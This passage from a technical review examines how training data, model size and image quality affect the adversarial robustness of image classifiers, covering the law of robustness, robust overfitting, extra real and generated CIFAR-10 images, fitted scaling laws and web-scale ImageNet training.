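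The proof is a counting argument. In high dimensions, a function that changes slowly is almost constant over nearly all inputs. A single function with Lipschitz constant L therefore matches n random labels with probability at most about exp(−nd/L²). A model with p parameters can represent roughly eᵖ distinguishable functions, so the probability that any of them fits is at most about exp(p − nd/L²), which is negligible unless p is at least about nd/L². The law is close to the best possible, because a model with n(d + 1) parameters can place a smooth bump on every training point and fit them all with a bounded Lipschitz constant.

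The theorem has three main assumptions:

- The weights must not be astronomically large, and the function must change smoothly with them. Otherwise a single parameter could encode an enormous list of functions.
- The inputs must satisfy isoperimetry, the property that slowly changing functions are almost constant. Gaussian distributions, uniform distributions on spheres and mixtures of these qualify.
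- The labels must be noisy, and the model must fit them more closely than the noise level.

Later work relaxes some of these assumptions. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) drops the condition on the inputs but proves a weaker bound. *A direct proof of a unified law of robustness for Bregman divergence* (2024) replaces squared error with a broad family of losses, which includes the common classification losses according to *Does Order Matter* (2026).

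The law's constants are too weak for it to be very informative about a particular network. In the explicit version quoted in *Four Extensions of the Universal Law of Robustness* (2026), the bound carries a factor of 1/512. Even with η = 1 and no logarithm, nd/p would have to exceed 262,000 before the theorem guaranteed a Lipschitz constant above 1. The example above therefore shows only how the bound scales.

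### Does the law apply to adversarial training?

Bubeck and Sellke point out several gaps between their theorem and adversarial training. The theorem relates training error to the Lipschitz constant, whereas experiments measure robust accuracy on new images, and they call the relation among these quantities an open problem. The theorem uses the ℓ2 norm, while most experiments use ℓ∞. It also doesn't apply to a model whose training stops before it fits the noise, so early stopping is a possible way around it. A network of fixed size doesn't have to become less smooth as the dataset grows, because it can leave some labels unfitted.

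The Lipschitz constant also measures the worst case over the whole input space. Bubeck and Sellke note that a model can fit all its training points while its average squared gradient is exponentially small, so a large Lipschitz constant doesn't mean that the model is fragile at typical inputs. The law implies that a small model can't fit the data smoothly, but it doesn't guarantee that a large one will.

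They compared the law with experiments, in a passage they call highly speculative. Mądry and colleagues had trained networks of different sizes on 60,000 images of handwritten digits. Robust accuracy jumped from about 10% to about 90% at around 200,000 parameters and reached 95% at around 3 million. Images have far fewer effective dimensions than pixels. If these have 15 to 150, the law requires roughly 1 to 10 million parameters. The 3 million at which accuracy reached 95% falls within that range, though the earlier jump came well below it.

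For ImageNet, they suggested that robustness would take 10 to 100 billion parameters, compared with 0.1 to 1 billion in the robust networks of the time. They raised the possibility that robust ImageNet models didn't exist yet because networks were too small. But this prediction assumes that the data's effective dimension is in the thousands. They also cite an estimate of about 40, which would require only 560 million parameters for their 14 million images, a size those networks already had. It is hard to draw any conclusion about ImageNet from a prediction that depends so heavily on one uncertain number.

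Architecture also involves more than parameter count. *A Law of Robustness for Weight-bounded Neural Networks* (2021) derives a bound that falls exponentially with the number of layers. Bubeck and Sellke's bound depends much less on depth, and hardly at all if the weight matrices stay moderate in size.

The link between data and network size still holds despite these objections. If a network is too small to fit more data smoothly, adding data may help little, but the same data could help a larger network. That would be another interaction between data and architecture, like the one in the Bernoulli model.

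### Unlimited data without attacks

*Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (Kumano, October 2026) proves a theorem about a different limit on data. It studies in-context learning, in which a model uses a few labelled examples in its input, called demonstrations, to classify a new item without changing its weights. The model is a linear transformer, a simplified transformer whose attention layers omit the usual softmax function.

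Kumano pretrains the model on T tasks, each with N demonstrations. Every task has two Gaussian classes with opposite means. The tasks share one mean vector μ and one covariance matrix Σ, with a random rotation applied to both for each task. The attacker may change the new item by a limited ℓ2 distance, smaller than the length of μ, but can't change the demonstrations.

With adversarial pretraining and enough layers, the model's robust error on an unseen task exceeds the lowest possible robust error by at most a constant times 1/√T + 1/N, so it approaches the optimum as T and N grow. With standard pretraining, a fixed gap generally remains even when T and N are infinite, unless all the directions that carry signal have the same variance.

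The reason is that the two kinds of training have different optimal classifiers. When Σ is diagonal with variances λᵢ, the best ordinary classifier gives feature i a weight of μᵢ/λᵢ. The best robust classifier uses μᵢ/(λᵢ + τ), where τ grows with the strength of the attack. If one feature has mean 1 and variance 1, and another has mean 0.1 and variance 0.01, the ordinary weights are 1 and 10, so the classifier relies mostly on a feature that a small attack can reverse. Against an attack of length 0.51, τ is 1 and the robust weights are 0.5 and 0.099.

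| Classifier | Clean error | Robust error |
|---|---|---|
| Best ordinary | 7.9% | 98.6% |
| Best robust | 15.4% | 30.9% |

These are the errors with perfect knowledge of the distribution. More data brings a model with standard pretraining closer to the first row, which is the wrong target for robustness.

Kumano's simulations suggest that robust accuracy can fall as the amount of data grows. In models pretrained on 1,000 synthetic tasks without attacks, raising the number of demonstrations from 10 to 1,000 increased clean accuracy from 84.6% to 98.4% but reduced robust accuracy from 63.5% to 45.1%. The last figure varied widely, with a standard deviation of 13 points over five runs. With adversarial pretraining, the same increase in demonstrations raised robust accuracy from 67.8% to 77.6%. Since the architecture and the amount of data were the same in both cases, the training objective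 accounts for the difference.

In an earlier paper, *Adversarially Pretrained Transformers May Be Universally Robust In-Context Learners*, Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki (2025) gave a weaker answer to the same question. They analysed a single-layer linear transformer under ℓ∞ attacks. Each pretraining task had one feature equal to the label and many weakly informative ones. They showed that adversarial pretraining teaches the model to find the strong features of a new task from clean demonstrations. But they bounded only the model's average score under attack, which doesn't determine robust accuracy.

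The newer theorems still cover a narrow family of tasks, because μ and Σ never change. They also describe the weights that minimise the training loss, and Kumano's proof that gradient-based training finds suitable weights covers only a two-layer case with most weights fixed. On Caltech-256, a collection of object photographs, six-layer transformers with ordinary attention reached 62.4% robust accuracy with adversarial pretraining and 23.8% without, though the attacker altered a compressed description of each image rather than its pixels.

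Neither paper covers the common practice of standard pretraining followed by adversarial training on the target task. The impossibility result doesn't apply to this practice because adversarial training changes the weights and can correct the target.

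## Experiments that add images and keep the network fixed

Experimenters can measure how much data a real image dataset requires by training the same network on different amounts of data while keeping everything else fixed.

### Training on less data

Schmidt and colleagues tested their theory on random, class-balanced subsets of CIFAR-10, SVHN and MNIST (a collection of handwritten digits). They built each larger subset by adding images to a smaller one. They trained networks on every subset, with and without attacks, and tested them against 20 steps of PGD.

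On all three datasets, reaching a given level of robust accuracy took far more training images than reaching the same level of clean accuracy. On SVHN, which is large enough to show where the curves flatten, clean accuracy stopped improving at a much smaller training set size than robust accuracy did.

These curves don't hold the network fixed, however. For each subset size and attack strength, Schmidt and colleagues plotted the best result over several training values of ε and different model sizes, because they wanted to describe the dataset rather than any one model. Suppose more data raises a small network's robust accuracy from 40% to 44% and a large one's from 35% to 50%. The best result then rises by 10 points, although the small network gained 4 and the large one gained 15. In general, the rise lies between the gain of the model that was best on the smaller set and the gain of the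 model that is best on the larger one.

*Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?* comes closer to keeping the network fixed. With 4,000 labelled CIFAR-10 images, conventional adversarial training of a 28-layer Wide ResNet reached 32.5% robust accuracy under a 20-step attack. With 32,000 more labelled images, the same kind of network reached 55.5%. On SVHN, 60,000 more images raised robust accuracy from 66.0% to 86.2%, at a small ε of 0.01. So more data improves robustness a great deal when the training set is smaller than the full dataset. Testing whether CIFAR-10's 50,000 images are still too few requires new images.

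### Robust overfitting

An experiment that adds images needs a baseline, a network trained without them, and it is easy to choose one that is too weak. In ordinary training, more passes through the data rarely harm accuracy on new images, so people train for as long as they can. *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* (Rice, Wong and Kolter, 2020) showed that this practice doesn't suit adversarial training, where robust accuracy on the test images at some point begins to fall while robust accuracy on the training images keeps rising. The paper calls this robust overfitting.

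On CIFAR-10, robust accuracy peaked at 56.8% shortly after epoch 100, when the training schedule first reduced the size of the weight updates, and fell to 48.6% by the end of training. An epoch is one pass through the training set. Smoother schedules gave smoother curves, with the same decline and a lower peak. The table shows robust accuracies converted from the reported error rates under ℓ∞ attacks. CIFAR-100 is similar to CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes.

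| Dataset | ε | Best during training | End of training | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 8/255 | 61.0% | 54.4% | 6.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 56.8% | 48.6% | 8.2 |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 28.1% | 21.4% | 6.7 |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 37.3% | 14.5% | 22.8 |

The remedy is early stopping, which means saving copies of the network during training and keeping the one with the highest robust accuracy on held-out images. Rice and colleagues used 1,000 held-out images to choose a copy of an 18-layer network, and it reached 53.1% robust accuracy, compared with 53.3% for the copy that did best on the test set itself. Wider networks were more robust but still needed early stopping, because at every width robust accuracy fell well below its peak by the end of training.

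Extra images also prevent most of this decline. If the baseline is trained without early stopping, the measured gain from the images therefore includes accuracy that early stopping alone would have preserved. For example, in the self-training experiment of Carmon and colleagues, a Wide ResNet-28-10 reached 62.5% robust accuracy with extra images. Without those images or early stopping, the same network reached 50.8% in one of their reports and 47.5% in another, so the images appeared to add 12 to 15 points. When they switched to the training settings of the TRADES paper and stopped early, the baseline rose to 54.1%, and the gain shrank to 8.4 points.

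Other protections against overfitting narrow the gap a little further. Gowal, Qin and colleagues (2020), in *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples*, averaged each network's weights over the course of training. This added 1.41 points without extra images and 0.73 with them, which reduced the apparent value of the images by about 0.7 points. Overfitting late in training explains part of the benefit of data, and most of the gain remains after a fair baseline removes that part.

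### Half a million extra photographs

The usual source of extra images for CIFAR-10 was 80 Million Tiny Images, a collection that its makers assembled by typing keywords into search engines and shrinking the results to 32 by 32 pixels. CIFAR-10 is itself a hand-labelled subset of this collection, so the extra images came from the same source as the test images. Most of the collection shows other things, though, and Carmon and colleagues had to pick out the relevant part:

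1. They deleted every picture that nearly duplicated a CIFAR-10 test image, which left 65.8 million.
2. They trained a classifier with eleven outputs, one for each CIFAR-10 class and one for "none of these", and took the 50,000 pictures it assigned most confidently to each of the ten classes.
3. They ran self-training on these pictures, with guessed labels from a classifier that was 96.0% accurate on CIFAR-10, and filled half of every batch with CIFAR-10 images and half with the new ones.

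The selection was imperfect. Many of the pictures under "frog" and "deer" show neither animal.

Gowal and colleagues ran the best-controlled comparison with these images. They trained a Wide ResNet-28-10 ten times on CIFAR-10 alone and ten times with the 500,000 extra images, which made the training set eleven times as large. They used early stopping in both conditions and tested with AutoAttack's main components and another strong attack. The extra images raised robust accuracy from 50.80% to 58.41%, with a spread of about a quarter of a point among runs in the same condition. Clean accuracy rose from 84.85% to 90.93%.

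The network with extra data also trained on batches eight times as large for a quarter as many steps, so it processed about 20 million attacked images in total rather than 10 million. This additional training is unlikely to explain the gain, because each CIFAR-10 image appeared about 200 times in both conditions, and the network without extra data had already passed its peak, so training it longer would probably have made it worse.

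The table compares this result with others from experiments that kept the network the same or nearly the same. The studies used different attacks, so figures are comparable only within a row.

| Study | Network | Images added | Without | With | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gowal and colleagues | Wide ResNet-28-10 | 500,000 | 50.8% | 58.4% | 7.6 |
| Gowal and colleagues | Wide ResNet-70-16 | 500,000 | 57.2% | 65.9% | 8.7 |
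| Carmon and colleagues | Wide ResNet-28-10 | 500,000 | 54.1% | 62.5% | 8.4 |
| Rice and colleagues | 18-layer ResNet | 500,000 | 53.3% | 59.8% | 6.5 |
| Carmon and colleagues, SVHN at ε = 4/255 | Wide ResNet-16-8 | 531,000 | 75.3% | 86.0% | 10.7 |
| *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?* | Wide ResNet, 34 layers | 200,000 | 52.6% | 53.4% | 0.8 |

Some of these gains are less certain than they look. With extra images, the 18-layer network's accuracy varied by several points from one epoch to the next, even after training had settled. Rice and colleagues reported its highest test score, which partly reflects chance. Its average over the last five epochs was 52.9%, no better than the early-stopped network without extra images. The SVHN gain may also be inflated, because the baseline may have overfitted. Both networks there trained for 98,000 steps, so the baseline went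 through its 73,000 images about 170 times, while the network with extra data went through its 604,000 images about 21 times. Carmon and colleagues don't mention early stopping in that comparison.

The last row differs from the others. *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?* reported a record robust accuracy of 56.30%, 3.7 points above the best earlier model, from the TRADES paper. But the record came from a network of 106 layers. With 34 layers, as in the TRADES model, and the same 200,000 extra images, robust accuracy was 53.35%. Four fifths of the reported improvement therefore appeared only with the deeper network.

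The 0.8 points may also understate the effect of the added images, since the TRADES network was somewhat wider. The gain would be 6.3 points over the experimenters' own 34-layer network with plain adversarial training, which scored 47.10%, but that comparison also changes the loss function. The attack matters too, since the lead over TRADES was 5.1 points under a weaker 20-step attack.

### Does the gain depend on the training recipe?

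Gowal and colleagues repeated their comparison with seven versions of the adversarial loss on the same network. The extra images added between 6.2 and 8.4 points each time, so the benefit doesn't depend on one particular loss. A variant of TRADES that uses cross-entropy to find its attacks was the best of the seven without extra images, but standard TRADES was the best with them. The ranking of the activation functions also changed, though the best one stayed the same.

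How the network is trained on the images matters more. In experiments by Carmon and colleagues, the same network reached 62.5% robust accuracy when trained with fixed guessed labels for 500,000 unlabelled images, but 56.5% when trained only to keep its answer stable under attack on those images. The gain from added data in these experiments therefore depends on the training method.

Much current work does not test whether more data helps. *Robust Alignment* (Wang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) proposes a new training method and describes leaving out additional data as a conventional fairness rule in adversarial training. Many methods in this line of work use altered copies of the training images instead of new ones. The rule keeps differences in data from affecting comparisons between methods, but the methods may rank differently when trained with millions of additional images.

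### Which extra images help

The extra images need only rough labels, as the theory predicted. On SVHN, where the extra images have true labels, Carmon and colleagues got 86.4% robust accuracy with those labels and 86.0% with guessed ones. Only 1.6% of the guesses were wrong, so this was an easy test of whether rough labels are enough.

*Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?* describes a harsher test, using 4,000 labelled CIFAR-10 images and 16,000 unlabelled ones whose guessed labels were deliberately corrupted. Robust accuracy hardly changed until more than a fifth of the labels were wrong. With half of them wrong, it had fallen by less than 10 points and was still 8 points above the best method that used no unlabelled images. Ordinary training was much more sensitive to wrong labels from a weak classifier, with clean accuracy falling by about 0.8 points for each additional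 percentage point of label error. The paper's explanation is that training on a mislabelled image still teaches the network to keep its prediction constant around that image.

Robust accuracy depends heavily on which images are added. In the same paper, adding 32,000 unlabelled CIFAR-10 images to the 4,000 labelled ones gave 54.1% robust accuracy. Adding 32,000 images from Tiny Images instead gave 48.6%, even though a classifier had selected them for their resemblance to CIFAR-10.

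Carmon and colleagues varied the relevance of the extra images while keeping their number at 500,000. They used a smaller Wide ResNet-40-2 and replaced a growing share of the images with random pictures from the collection. Robust accuracy rose almost steadily with the share of relevant images. At 80% it was close to its level with the full selected set, and with only random pictures the gain was negligible. Since the number of extra images and the training procedure stayed the same, the benefit comes from what the images show, and not merely from diluting the original training set.

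The share of each batch given to extra images has a smaller effect. When a batch is half CIFAR-10 and half extra, each of the 500,000 extra images appears a tenth as often as each original. Gowal and colleagues found that the best mix was three parts original to seven parts extra, which added 0.95 points. As they increased the share of originals, robust accuracy fell back to its level without extra data. Tuning the mix gained them more than half as much as going from 200,000 extra images to 500,000, so an experiment that varies the amount of data at a fixed mix may miss part of the effect.

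### More images or more training?

Larger datasets usually come with longer training, so the effects of the two are easy to confuse. An experiment by Gowal and colleagues separates them fairly well. They used a new classifier to select pools of 200,000, 500,000 and 1 million images from Tiny Images. Under their standard settings, the network trains on about 10 million extra images, counting repeats, whatever the size of the pool. A larger pool therefore means more distinct images and fewer repeats of each.

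| Distinct extra images | Appearances of each | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 50.80% |
| 200,000 | about 50 | 57.29% |
| 500,000 | about 20 | 59.12% |
| 1,000,000 | about 10 | 58.89% |

The first 200,000 images raised robust accuracy by 6.5 points, and the next 300,000 raised it by only 1.8. Gowal and colleagues call the last increase in images detrimental, but the fall of 0.23 points is no larger than the spread among repeated runs of their baseline. Which images were selected had a bigger effect, as the new set of 500,000 beat Carmon and colleagues' set of the same size by 0.7 points.

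The designers of this experiment ranked the images by the classifier's confidence and took the top of the list, so, as they point out, each larger set also contained less relevant images. A levelling-off could therefore mean that the network had enough data or that the collection had run out of good images. The pattern is sharper in *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?*, where going from 200,000 to 500,000 images cut robust accuracy from 53.35% to 48.99% and clean accuracy from 85.85% to 78.34%. The experimenters in that study blamed irrelevant images. They also found that networks trained on these larger sets had low robust accuracy even on their training images, which suggests that the networks were too small or had not trained for long enough.

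Carmon and colleagues avoided the problem of relevance by drawing random subsets of their 500,000 images. With 100,000 images, the gain was about half as large as with all 500,000, so returns diminish even when relevance stays constant. But their baseline was the published TRADES model, a slightly larger network, and they used the same settings for every subset. With 40,000 extra images, the result was worse than with none. They suspected the settings didn't suit such a small set and warned against reading a trend into the curve.

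The best length of training depends on the number of images. Long training lowers robust accuracy without extra images but keeps improving it when there are enough of them, as it did for the transformer of Wu and colleagues. An experimenter who trains on both datasets for the length that suits the small one will therefore underestimate the benefit of extra images, while using the length that suits the large one, without early stopping, will overestimate it. The fairest comparison uses the best length for each dataset, chosen on held-out images.

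### Generated images

Generative models removed the limit on the number of relevant images. *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (2023) describes CIFAR-10 experiments with 20 million images generated by the diffusion model EDM. Without generated images, the network performed best around epoch 87 of 400, as expected from robust overfitting. With them, it performed best at the end of training, early stopping made little difference, and short training left it underfitted.

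Gowal and colleagues trained a 70-layer Wide ResNet with 500,000 extra real images and got 65.88% accuracy under AutoAttack. The 70-layer RobustBench model trained with 50 million generated images gets 70.69%. Training recipes also changed in the three years between these results, so the whole difference can't be attributed to the generated images.

Why generated images help is puzzling, because a diffusion model trained only on CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images can't add information about the ten classes beyond what those images contain. The lower bounds for "any learner" still apply, because training a generator and then training a classifier on its output is a way of learning from the original data.

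The Gaussian model shows how generated data can help within that limit. In the earlier worked example, averaging four training examples gave a robust error of 71%, while the best possible learner had 3%. Suppose a generator estimates the class mean by averaging the same four examples, then produces unlimited new examples around that estimate. A classifier that averages the new examples recovers the same estimate, so its robust error is still 71%.

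If the generator has the best learner's rule built in, a classifier that averages the generator's output will approach that learner's 3% error, even though the classifier itself has no such rule. The generated examples pass the generator's assumptions to the classifier. They can make up for a weakness in how the classifier learns, but they can't beat the limit set by the original data.

A diffusion model makes assumptions about what realistic pictures look like, and a classifier doesn't otherwise acquire this knowledge from 50,000 labels. One explanation for the benefit is that a steady supply of new pictures prevents overfitting, which is supported by the EDM experiments, where the late decline disappears. Preventing overfitting probably doesn't explain all of the benefit, since real extra images still add 6 to 9 points over baselines with early stopping.

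Another explanation is that generated pictures fill the gaps between the training images, which matters because a robust network's answer has to stay constant around every plausible picture. The results on label noise fit this account, because they show that a picture can help even when its label is wrong. The failures of simpler ways to enlarge a dataset fit it too. Rice and colleagues tried blanking out patches of the training images and blending pairs of them. With early stopping, these methods reached 53.3% and 53.7%, against 53.3% for the same network without them. New pictures made from pieces of old ones evidently don't fill the gaps that matter for robustness.

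If coverage is what matters, a better generator should help more at the same number of images. The title of the 2023 paper reports this effect. But even when the classifier stays fixed, an experiment with generated images can vary both the number of images and the quality of the generator, a second network with its own architecture and training. To attribute a gain to the number of images, an experimenter has to hold the generator fixed too.

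## Experiments that vary data and model size together

To learn whether a larger network gains more from the same images, an experimenter has to train networks of several sizes on datasets of several sizes. Bartoldson and colleagues did this with generated CIFAR-10 images, and varied the quality of the images separately from their number.

### The grid of training runs

They trained eight Wide ResNets with 6 to 316 million parameters on images of seven quality levels. Their measure of quality was the Fréchet inception distance (FID). To compute it, one passes real and generated images through a fixed image-recognition network, which turns each image into a list of numbers, and compares the means μ and covariances Σ of the two sets:

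$$\mathrm{FID}=\|\mu_r-\mu_g\|^2+\mathrm{Tr}\big(\Sigma_r+\Sigma_g-2(\Sigma_r\Sigma_g)^{1/2}\big)$$

A lower FID means a closer match between generated and real images. FID is an imperfect measure because the real images are usually the generator's own training set, so a generator that only copied that set would score close to 0 without adding any new images.

| Generator | Denoising steps | FID | Images generated |
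|---|---|---|---|
| EDM | 5 | 35.54 | 30 million |
| EDM | 6 | 14.26 | 30 million |
| EDM | 7 | 6.79 | 100 million |
| EDM | 10 | 2.48 | 30 million |
| EDM | 20 | 1.82 | 100 million |
| PFGM++ | 18 | 1.76 | 100 million |
| Discriminator Guidance | 20 | 1.65 | 100 million |

Five of the seven quality levels came from the same diffusion model, stopped after different numbers of steps, so image quality varied while the generator's architecture and training stayed the same. Each network trained on 5, 10 and 30 million images of every quality, and on 70 and 100 million where enough existed, which makes 232 combinations. The batch size and learning rate varied with dataset size, following a preliminary search, so settings that suit small datasets didn't handicap the large ones.

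Each network saw almost every image only once, so a larger dataset always came with longer training, and the measured effect of data includes the effect of that extra training. Results collected in *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (Huang, Chen and Lin, 2026) indicate that longer training doesn't explain the whole effect. With one million generated images, doubling the training of a Wide ResNet-28-10 raised its robust accuracy only from 63.35% to 63.96%. With 20 million images and training three times as long as the doubled schedule, it reached 67.31%.

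### The fitted law

Bartoldson and colleagues summarised their runs with a scaling law, a formula that predicts the test loss L from the number of parameters N and the number of training images D:

$$L=\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}+\frac{B'}{D^{\beta}}+E'$$

The loss is the TRADES loss, which combines performance on clean and attacked images. The first term is the loss due to the network's limited size, and the second is the loss due to limited data. E′ is the loss that remains however large both become. The fitted constants are A = 6.69, α = 0.24 and β = 0.23, and image quality enters through the other two:

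$$B'=9.89\,(1+\mathrm{FID})^{-0.28},\qquad E'=0.48\,(1+\mathrm{FID})^{0.16}$$

Lower-quality images raise the minimum loss and reduce the benefit of adding more images. When FID rises from 1.65 to 6.79, the minimum loss, E′, increases from 0.56 to 0.67, and B′, which determines how much additional images can reduce the loss, falls from 7.5 to 5.6.

The formula accurately predicted the losses for two quality levels that had played no part in the fit. It did poorly on the worst images, however, so Bartoldson and colleagues also fitted a second formula, in which poor quality can stop additional images from helping at all:

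$$L=\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}+\Big(\frac{B}{D}+(Q\cdot\mathrm{FID})^{\kappa/\beta}\Big)^{\beta}+E'$$

More images make almost no difference once B/D is much smaller than the quality term beside it. With the fitted values (B = 7,000, Q = 0.007, κ = 0.6 and β = 0.22), the two terms are equal at about 300,000 images for the worst quality, 28 million for FID 6.79 and 1.3 billion for FID 1.65. The smallest set of the worst images already had 5 million, so adding more would have made almost no difference.

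### The value of doubling data or parameters

The older of the two leaderboard models compared at the start, a WideResNet-70-16, has 267 million parameters and was trained on about 100 million images, counting repeats. With those values and an FID of 1.65, the three terms of the first formula are 0.064, 0.109 and 0.561, which add up to a loss of 0.733. Bartoldson and colleagues use a fitted line, 1.2575 − 0.7496L, to convert the loss L into accuracy under a 40-step PGD attack, which gives 70.8%. The model scored 70.69% under AutoAttack, where accuracy tends to be about a point lower than under the PGD attack.

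| Change from this point | Predicted loss | Predicted robust accuracy | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.733 | 70.8% | – |
| Twice the parameters | 0.724 | 71.5% | 0.7 |
| Twice the images | 0.717 | 72.0% | 1.2 |
| Both | 0.708 | 72.7% | 1.9 |
| FID of 0 instead of 1.65 | 0.687 | 74.3% | 3.5 |

Doubling either the images or the parameters doubles the compute, so at this point adding data is the better use of compute. For a network of 20 million parameters, doubling the network's size would help more, adding 1.4 points, while doubling the data would still add 1.2.

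For the two leaderboard models, which are three points apart, the same calculation predicts a gap of 2.9 points. The newer model has 366 million parameters and was trained on 500 million images, counting repeats. About 2.5 points of the predicted gap come from the data and 0.35 from the larger network. The 2.5 points attributed to data include the effect of training on five times as many examples, and the calculation ignores the slightly better quality of the newer images.

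### Tests of the law

Training compute is proportional to N times D, so the formula also gives the best split of a fixed compute budget between network size and data, which depends on image quality. The table uses the published constants, which are rounded, and the older leader's budget.

| FID | Best number of parameters | Best number of images |
|---|---|---|
| 6.79 | 177 million | 151 million |
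| 1.65 | 93 million | 287 million |
| 0 | 52 million | 513 million |

Additional images reduce loss more when their quality is higher, so better data favours a smaller network trained for longer. The better of two network sizes may therefore depend on the quality of the images used to compare them.

All versions of the law implied that the older leader, with 267 million parameters, was too large for the amount of data it had. Bartoldson and colleagues tested this by using the same compute to train a network of 79 million parameters, which could then process over three times as many images. It reached 71.59% under AutoAttack, 0.9 points above the older leader. The formula predicts a gain of only about 0.4 points from dividing the compute differently. Some of the remaining gain may come from the better generators used for part of the images, and some may be chance.

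Their largest run produced the 73.71% model. The formula gives 73.6% for that network size and amount of data, so it was still accurate at five times the largest dataset in the grid. A third model, trained only on 300 million generated images, each seen once, reached 71.7%.

### What the formula assumes

The formula adds the effects of data and network size, with no interaction term. Under it, doubling the data from 100 to 200 million images reduces loss by the same amount for a network with 20 million parameters as for one with 267 million. Because the conversion from loss to accuracy is linear, the predicted gain in accuracy is also the same. The formula assumes this equal benefit, and its good fit supports the assumption less than it seems to.

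Bartoldson and colleagues left out the runs of networks with under 100 million parameters on more than 10 million good images, because small networks underfitted these larger datasets. That removed 12 of the 40 runs on the best images. In the omitted runs, the smallest network's loss on large datasets was higher than the formula predicts, so it gained less from additional data than the larger networks did, which is an interaction between model size and amount of data. The interaction may be modest at the sizes that matter in practice, because including the omitted runs hardly changed the formula's constants. The successful 79-million-parameter model also falls within the omitted range.

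The law covers only one dataset and one family of networks. "Model size" means the depth and width of a Wide ResNet, so the constants don't show what would happen with a transformer or a different activation function.

### The ceiling near 90%

If both the network and the dataset grow without limit, the loss falls to E′. For the best generated images, E′ is 0.56, which corresponds to a robust accuracy of 83.7%. For hypothetical images with an FID of 0, E′ is 0.48, which corresponds to 89.8%. The second formula gives a minimum loss of 0.52 for the same hypothetical images, or a robust accuracy of 86.8%. These are long extrapolations, since the predicted loss for the largest network in the grid, trained on 100 million of the best images, is still 0.73.

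Reaching even 80% accuracy, well below the ceiling, with images of FID 1.65 would take about 200 times as many parameters and 200 times as many images as the older leading model used, or about 40,000 times the compute. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that matching human performance would take about 10³⁰ operations even with unlimited perfect data, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 high-end graphics processors.

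Their estimate of human performance comes from three team members who classified the 2,629 attacked images that had fooled the team's best model. They were right about 64% of the time on average, about 25 points lower than on the same images before the attack. If they had classified the other 7,371 attacked images correctly, which nobody tested, their average accuracy over the whole test set would be 90.46%. Under the same assumption, GPT-4's would be 85.31%.

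An image counted as invalid if fewer than two of the four raters (the three people and GPT-4) recognised the labelled object and no person did so with high confidence. For 39% of the 727 invalid images, most of the human raters gave the same wrong answer as the model, so the attack had effectively turned the object into a different animal or vehicle. Excluding the invalid images raises the model's score to 79.49% and the human estimate to 96.46%.

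The closeness of the extrapolated 89.8% to the human 90.46% hints at a ceiling, but it is weak evidence that the ceiling is at exactly that level. The three raters were a small and unrepresentative sample, all from the research team. Roughly three of the 9.5 points they missed came from pictures they had also misread before the attack. The attack also targeted the network rather than the raters, so their score doesn't measure how robust people are. And a network could still give the correct answer on an invalid image by returning the original label for a picture that now looks like something else. It is safer to conclude only that some of the remaining error comes from the test itself.

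Although people also misclassify many of the attacked images that the best model gets wrong, current networks have faults that people don't share. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, started from random noise and adjusted it until a network assigned it to a given class with over 90% confidence. For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, the resulting images varied in about 3,060 of the 3,072 possible directions, compared with about 10 for real photographs of one class. Across 18 networks, this number fell as robust accuracy rose, but it stayed far above the level of natural images, so even the most robust networks confidently classify a vast range of images that no person would recognise.

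### More compute without much more data

In *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness*, Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues (2023) trained 320 Wide ResNets on CIFAR-10 and reached a more pessimistic estimate of how much robustness additional compute can provide. They varied the network size from 36 to 266 million parameters, as well as the loss, the activation function, the number of attack steps and the length of training. They varied the data only between no generated images and one million.

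The best accuracy at each level of compute grew in proportion to compute raised to the power 0.01. At 60% robust accuracy, ten times the compute would add about 1.4 points, but this estimate is rough because the exponent is rounded to one digit. The formula of Bartoldson and colleagues predicts about 3 points for the same increase, split between a larger network and more images, starting from the older leading model. The difference is plausible because much of the compute in the earlier study went to stronger attacks and more passes over the same images.

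Adding a million generated images also increased the effect of model size on accuracy. It reduced the effects of the loss function and of averaging the weights over training, which were large without generated images. Extra compute improved accuracy noticeably more with the additional data.

Debenedetti and colleagues could not reproduce one of the results they built on. A WideResNet-70-16 trained with a published recipe and a million generated images scored 59.92%, while the original paper had reported 63.58%. They checked their code and settings but did not find the cause. The 3.7-point gap is larger than the one between the two leaderboard models, so effects of this size are credible only when the same team trains both models with the same code.

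### Web-scale training on ImageNet

Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, trained on up to about a billion real images instead of generated ones and tested on ImageNet-1k. Their method, AdvXL, makes adversarial training feasible at this scale by splitting it into two stages. A long first stage uses shrunken images and a weak attack, usually a single PGD step. A short second stage uses full-sized images and three PGD steps.

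The web images have captions instead of class labels, so the network learns to give each attacked web image a representation close to that of its caption. The caption's representation comes from the frozen text encoder of CLIP, a model trained to match images with text.

The next table groups the main runs by what changed. The figures are robust accuracies under a 20-step PGD attack with ε = 4/255. ViT-B, ViT-L and ViT-H are vision transformers of increasing size.

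| What changed | Comparison | Before | After | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network size | ViT-B to ViT-L on ImageNet-1k | 52.5% | 54.7% | 2.2 |
| Network size | ViT-L to ViT-H on ImageNet-1k | 54.7% | 54.9% | 0.2 |
| Data | ViT-L, adding ImageNet-21k | 54.7% | 56.1% | 1.4 |
| Training length | ViT-L on both datasets, first stage three times as long | 56.1% | 58.3% | 2.2 |
| Network size | ViT-L to ViT-H on both datasets, with the longer training | 58.3% | 60.5% | 2.2 |

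The data comparison is the best controlled of these, and it fills a gap left by the CIFAR-10 grid. The same network processed the same number of images, but they came from a pool about ten times as large, so each appeared about a tenth as often. The gain of 1.4 points is therefore due to the greater variety of images and not to additional training. Tripling the length of the first stage afterwards added more, 2.2 points. Longer training seems to need the larger dataset to be worthwhile, since Wang and colleagues had found diminishing gains from it on ImageNet-1k alone.

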